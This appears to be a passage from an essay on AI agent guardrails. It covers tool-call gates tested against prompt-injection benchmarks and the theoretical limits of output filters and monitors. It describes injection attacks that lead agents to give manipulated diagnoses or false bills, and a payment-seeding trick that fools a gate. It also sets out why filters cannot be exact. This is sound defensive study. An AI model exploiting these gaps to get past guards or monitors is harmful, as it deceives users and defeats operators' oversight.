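- Records of the customer's consent must be right. In the τ²-bench tests, another language model produced them and sometimes made mistakes.

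On τ²-bench, five agent models made at least 33 policy-breaking calls that changed data when they ran without a gate. With the gate they made none, as expected from the proof. The gate blocked 1,702 calls in total. When the gate returned the broken rule to the agent, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the gate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An agent can still loop even if its gate always halts. One small model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions when the gate didn't explain why it blocked them, and 144 blocked calls for 104 different actions when it did. The agent's loop therefore still needs a cap, as do the guardrail frameworks with loops.

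The researchers also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, another benchmark of prompt injection. The share of successful attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% when the attack addressed the agent directly, and from 22.3% to 3.8% when it was hidden in other material. But the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The gate could only let agents read data, so most tasks that required changing data failed. In the medical tasks, it even blocked agents from registering patients, and the completion rate fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely change data, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

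LEANGUARD also blocks calls whose effects it can't determine. Almost half of these were general shell commands, which can run any program. By Rice's theorem, no checker can predict the effects of all such commands, so a safe gate has to block some harmless ones.

Neither LEANGUARD nor NOMOS checks what the agent tells the user. LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it. The harm was in the agent's reply, which gave, for example, a manipulated diagnosis or a false bill amount. A company that wants to prevent this also needs a filter for text.

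### When a fact is missing or false

A gate must allow or block a call even when facts a rule needs are missing. For example, if a rule forbids payments from suspended accounts and the account's status is missing, LEANGUARD blocks the payment. In NOMOS, a "forbidden" rule allows the call if its fact is missing, whereas a precondition blocks it, so the compiler gives preconditions priority for confirmations and authorisations.

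*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy whose evaluation causes an error. If the missing status causes an error in a forbid policy, a permit policy can still allow the payment. Cedar's validator can find most such errors in advance if the application describes its data correctly.

A false fact can be worse than a missing one. NOMOS takes facts only from the user's messages and tool results, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user agreed. But Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker might send the victim a small payment to appear in the transaction history. The gate would then treat the attacker as a known recipient and allow payments to them. Proving that the gate applies its rules correctly would not prevent this.

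### Light checks or full proof

Light checks are useful because they find the mistakes that occurred most often in practice, and they run in milliseconds. A company can rerun most of them whenever somebody edits the rules. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that another system, VeriGuard, gives a stronger guarantee by proving that its policy code meets a formal contract, but each policy then needs such a contract. The weakness of NOMOS is that nothing proves its gate evaluates the conditions correctly, and outsiders can't check this because the company behind it has not released the program.

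A full proof removes that doubt for every possible history, including unusual ones no test covers. This matters most for policies that depend on the order of events, where programming errors are easy to make and hard to notice. But the LEANGUARD proof shows only that the gate's decisions match the formal policy, not that the policy allows useful work. If the policy contained the original "authenticate first" rule, the gate would correctly block every call, and the proof would still hold.

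Cedar's check for policies that deny everything would not find this deadlock either, if the application supplied the customer's login status as a fact. The analyser would find that the policy allows a request from an authenticated customer. It examines one request at a time and doesn't check whether the customer can ever become authenticated.

For rules that block a tool until some fact holds, a program could check the whole list for deadlocks:

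1. Start with the facts that hold at the beginning or that the user can supply.
2. Find every tool that the rules allow, given these facts.
3. Add all the facts that those tools could establish, and repeat until nothing new appears.

The search ends because there are finitely many facts, and any tool still blocked when it ends can never run. In the login and order lookup example, the search starts with neither fact, so neither tool is available and the search stops immediately. This reveals the deadlock that NOMOS misses.

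## Filters specified by meaning: when the specification is the obstacle

A tool-call gate can work well because a rule can name the action it forbids. Many output filters have the harder task of blocking text for what it means or what it would cause, such as a false claim or a program that destroys files. Such a filter may halt on every text and still be impossible to get right, because no algorithm can apply its specification.

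Amer and colleagues determine when this happens. They treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite text. A guard reads the prompt and the text and always halts with a verdict. An exact guard is one whose verdicts are never wrong.

### When an exact guard exists

If the model can produce every finite text, given a suitable prompt and seed, then by the main theorem an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

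If there is such an algorithm, it can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden:

1. Try one combination of prompt and seed after another until the model produces the text.
2. Give the guard this text together with the prompt that produced it.
3. If the guard blocks the text, it is forbidden. Otherwise it is permitted.

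The search always ends because the model can produce every text. The search is needed because an exact guard only has to be right about texts the model can produce in response to the given prompt. Together, the three steps decide the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, no exact guard can exist, even one that is itself a language model.

Every guard for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many texts, so correcting mistakes as they turn up will never remove them all. If a guard misclassified only finitely many texts, its developers could list them as exceptions, and the policy would be decidable. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

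Random choices don't help either. Amer and colleagues show that for any guard that tosses coins but always halts, there is some text it gets wrong at least half the time. If the guard were right more than half the time on every text, a program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and choose the more likely verdict, which would always be correct.

### A simple policy and a guard that resists checking

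An operator may also want to check a guard that somebody else wrote. This can be impossible in general, even for a simple policy. For example, a short program can exactly enforce a policy that forbids every text containing the word "secret". But that policy forbids infinitely many texts, and for any such policy, no algorithm can decide from the code of an arbitrary guard whether the guard is sound, meaning that it blocks every forbidden text.

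For the proof, take any Turing machine and build a guard around it. The guard counts the characters in the text, runs the machine for that many steps, and passes the text only if the machine has halted by then. If the machine halts after 40 steps, the guard gives these verdicts:

| Text | Characters | Machine halted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `secret` | 6 | no | block |
| `secret` and 33 exclamation marks | 39 | no | block |
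| `secret` and 34 exclamation marks | 40 | yes | pass |

If the machine never halts, the guard blocks every text, so it is sound. If it halts, the guard passes every text above a certain length, including forbidden ones, so it is unsound. A tool that could decide whether such guards are sound would therefore solve the halting problem.

All these guards halt on every text, and the number of machine steps they run never exceeds the text's length. Proving that a filter halts quickly does not make its behaviour checkable, as the length-reducing rules that simulate programs also showed.

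Testing can't prove that a guard for the "secret" policy is sound, though it can show that one is unsound. The operator can avoid the problem by writing a guard that only searches for the word, which is easy to prove correct.

### Form, truth and behaviour

Whether a policy is decidable depends on which property of a text it restricts. Policies about form are usually easy to check. If the banned phrasings form a regular language, a finite-state machine can check a text in one pass. Such a policy can include some context, such as banning a word unless a certain other word follows it. Checking that brackets are correctly nested is also decidable, though it takes more memory than a finite-state machine has.

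Truth is harder to enforce, even in mathematics. A policy might forbid every false statement about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and no true ones. A guard can easily catch "2 + 2 = 5", but statements about all whole numbers can be harder to check. An exact guard would have to pass either the Collatz conjecture or its negation and block the other. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list all the true statements of this kind without also listing false ones, so the policy is undecidable. Amer and colleagues add that a model that writes only true statements of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones. However, an algorithm can decide all the statements that involve addition but not multiplication.

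Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice proved in 1953, limits how well a filter can enforce policies about what a program does. No algorithm can decide whether a program has a given property if the property depends only on what the program computes and holds for some programs but not others. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete the user's files. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that first simulates the machine, without doing anything else, and deletes the files if the simulation ends. This program is forbidden exactly when the machine halts, so a filter that enforced the policy exactly would solve the halting problem. The argument only requires that the model can write these programs, not that it can produce every text.

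Rice's original theorem covers properties of the results that programs return. A program can do damage without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues prove a version that covers properties of programs' actions. It applies to every policy that forbids some programs and permits others based on what they do.

A narrower policy may still be decidable. A guard can check whether a program deletes files within its first 1,000 steps on a given input by simulating those steps. If the model writes only programs that halt within a number of steps that can be calculated from their text, the guard can simulate them to the end.

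The case of text that persuades a person to do harm is less clear. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly as instructed, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do this, and the researchers say their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Stopping an action, or holding it back

No guard can always determine from a program's text whether the program will delete files, but a monitor can stop the program when it is about to do so. The monitor prevents every deletion and never stops a program that deletes nothing. Tool-call gates work the same way. This works only if the operator can specify the harmful actions and the monitor can detect and stop all of them. If the harm lies in delivering a text that an undecidable policy forbids, the monitor must determine whether the text is forbidden before it is delivered, so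 it has the same limitation as the guard.

Schneider shows in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. These are policies whose every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be put right later. To enforce "send no message after reading a file", for example, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, but the monitor's author has to identify every way the program could send a message.

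A policy that a customer who pays must eventually receive the goods is not a safety property. Delivery could always still come, so there is never a right moment for a monitor to stop the seller's program. If the goods must arrive within ten program steps, the monitor can stop the program before it exceeds that limit. A deadline of ten seconds can't be enforced this way, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

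A monitor that checks one conversation at a time also can't detect some violations of a policy against leaking information. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer only when a user guesses a secret name correctly. The refusal looks harmless on its own, and it reveals the name only because the chatbot would have answered a wrong guess.

Output filters can often do more than stop the output. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor must make every run obey the policy without changing the meaning of runs that already do. If it has to pass on each permitted action before seeing the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, it can still enforce only safety properties, even with these powers. If it may hold actions back, it can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check, by withholding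 actions until the run so far obeys the policy and then releasing them.

This affects chatbots that display their answers word by word. Suppose every answer that names a medicine must also contain a warning. If the name appears first, a filter that can only stop the answer may cut off one that would have included the warning, but if it lets the answer continue, the warning may never come. A filter that holds back the whole answer can check it before displaying it. A filter that can insert text could add a warning immediately, as long as a second warning later does no harm.

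The freedom to edit does not help with undecidable policies, because Ligatti and colleagues assume that a program can test whether a run obeys the policy. Checking programs before they run has the same limit. According to Amer and colleagues, *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, proves that such a check can enforce a property exactly when the property is decidable.

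### Short outputs, unknown readers and slow filters

If a model's outputs have a maximum length, an exact guard exists for any policy, because the guard could contain a list of the forbidden texts. A length limit also makes some guards easy to check. If the limit is 1,000 characters, one can check the guard built around a Turing machine by running the machine for 1,000 steps and seeing whether it halts.

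For an undecidable policy, however, somebody would have to find the right list. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any length limit and produce an exact guard for it. Such an algorithm would let us classify any text by producing the guard for that text's length and running it. Their proof doesn't settle whether someone can find an exact guard for one particular limit, or how much computation that guard would need.

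Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raise a difficulty that remains even when outputs are short. They distinguish semantic censorship, which is based on what a text means, from syntactic censorship, which is based on patterns in the text itself. They apply Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs, but acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real systems with limited outputs and memory. Their second argument does not require unlimited outputs or memory. What a text means depends on its reader, who may have information that the filter lacks. Suppose a policy forbids any text from which its reader could recover forbidden content. If the model can express its answers in any form a user requests, and the filter cannot determine what the reader knows, then the filter cannot clear any text, and the policy has to forbid either everything or nothing.

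This does not contradict the existence of exact guards for short outputs, because Amer and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed set of texts that does not change with the reader. Glukhov and colleagues also assume a language model that follows such instructions perfectly, and note that existing models may not. They suggest syntactic rules and access controls like those used in computer security, since checking whether a text contains a given pattern is easy. But an operator who takes this advice replaces the original policy with another, and still has to judge how well the patterns capture the meaning.

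Even if an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) considers harm that shows only in an output's long-term consequences, such as those of a complicated business plan. It assumes that nobody can solve certain cryptographic puzzles faster than a set time. From this it proves that a model can exist whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Working out the actual harm may take far longer than either the filter or the model has.

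The researchers constructed both the model and the measure of harm for their proof, so the theorem describes a worst case and does not show that any deployed model behaves this way. They point out that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in the output. They conclude that external filters cannot ensure safety and that auditors should have access to a model's internals. The theorem supports the claim about filters in the worst case, but it does not show that access to the internals would be enough to ensure safety.

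### Guaranteed halting, particular proofs and error rates

Researchers disagree about what to do with these results. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also start from Rice's theorem and accept that no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether its outputs always satisfy a judge, which they model as a program that approves or rejects each output. They therefore want developers to build systems only from parts with proven properties and to guarantee that every system halts, for example with a step counter.

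If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a program can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and submit each output to the judge. Melo and colleagues conclude that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. They acknowledge that guaranteed halting doesn't make a system aligned.

The argument depends on the fixed input length as much as on halting. The guards built around Turing machines halt on every text, yet no algorithm can decide which of them are sound, because the texts can be any length. Even when the length is fixed, there are soon too many cases to check. Just ten characters of ordinary text, at eight bits each, allow 2⁸⁰ possibilities, a number Melo and colleagues give as an example of a manageable scale. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

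Melo and colleagues also propose a method that takes less work because it needs no exhaustive check. The system runs the judge on every output and replaces each rejected output with a fixed one that the judge accepts, so nothing the judge rejects can reach the user. The model must halt for this to work, because the judge can't assess an answer that never arrives. The method also requires a judge that applies the policy correctly to every text, and no such judge exists if the policy is undecidable. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

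Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises a different objection, which concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that an exhaustive search can verify one fixed, finite system, although it may take far too long. But he argues that a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for every finite form it might take. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures. This objection matters little for a rule-based filter, which changes only when somebody edits it. Its operator can verify the current version and repeat the work after each edit.

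Amer and colleagues think it is still worthwhile to prove things about particular guards and to measure error rates. The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a given guard is sound, just as Rice's theorem did not prevent researchers from verifying an operating-system kernel. A guard can also pass only texts it can show to be harmless and block the rest. To enforce a policy on file deletion, for example, it could pass only programs that contain no command capable of deleting anything. It would block some harmless programs too, and the operator has to decide whether that is acceptable. Amer and colleagues caution that this blocking can do harm, because a blocked text might have contained a warning or a remedy that somebody needed.

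A guard that is wrong about infinitely many texts may still rarely make mistakes, because the model may hardly ever write those texts. For any policy and any realistic pattern of use, there is a sound guard that blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes. It could use a long list that covers, say, 99.9% of what the model writes, pass the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. As with short outputs, no algorithm can compile such lists for an undecidable policy in every case, but the theorem sets no minimum average error.

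A low average error is little evidence of how a guard will perform against attackers, who look for the texts on which it fails. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for the expected loss per use: the share of uses that are attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the guard handles ordinary texts.

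They therefore recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect state the error rate it tolerates and the pattern of use and kind of attacker it assumes. An operator can test such a requirement. If a filter catches all of 3,000 forbidden outputs drawn at random from ordinary use, the operator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 such outputs. This figure assumes that people labelled the outputs correctly, and it does not apply to attackers, whose success rate needs a separate test.
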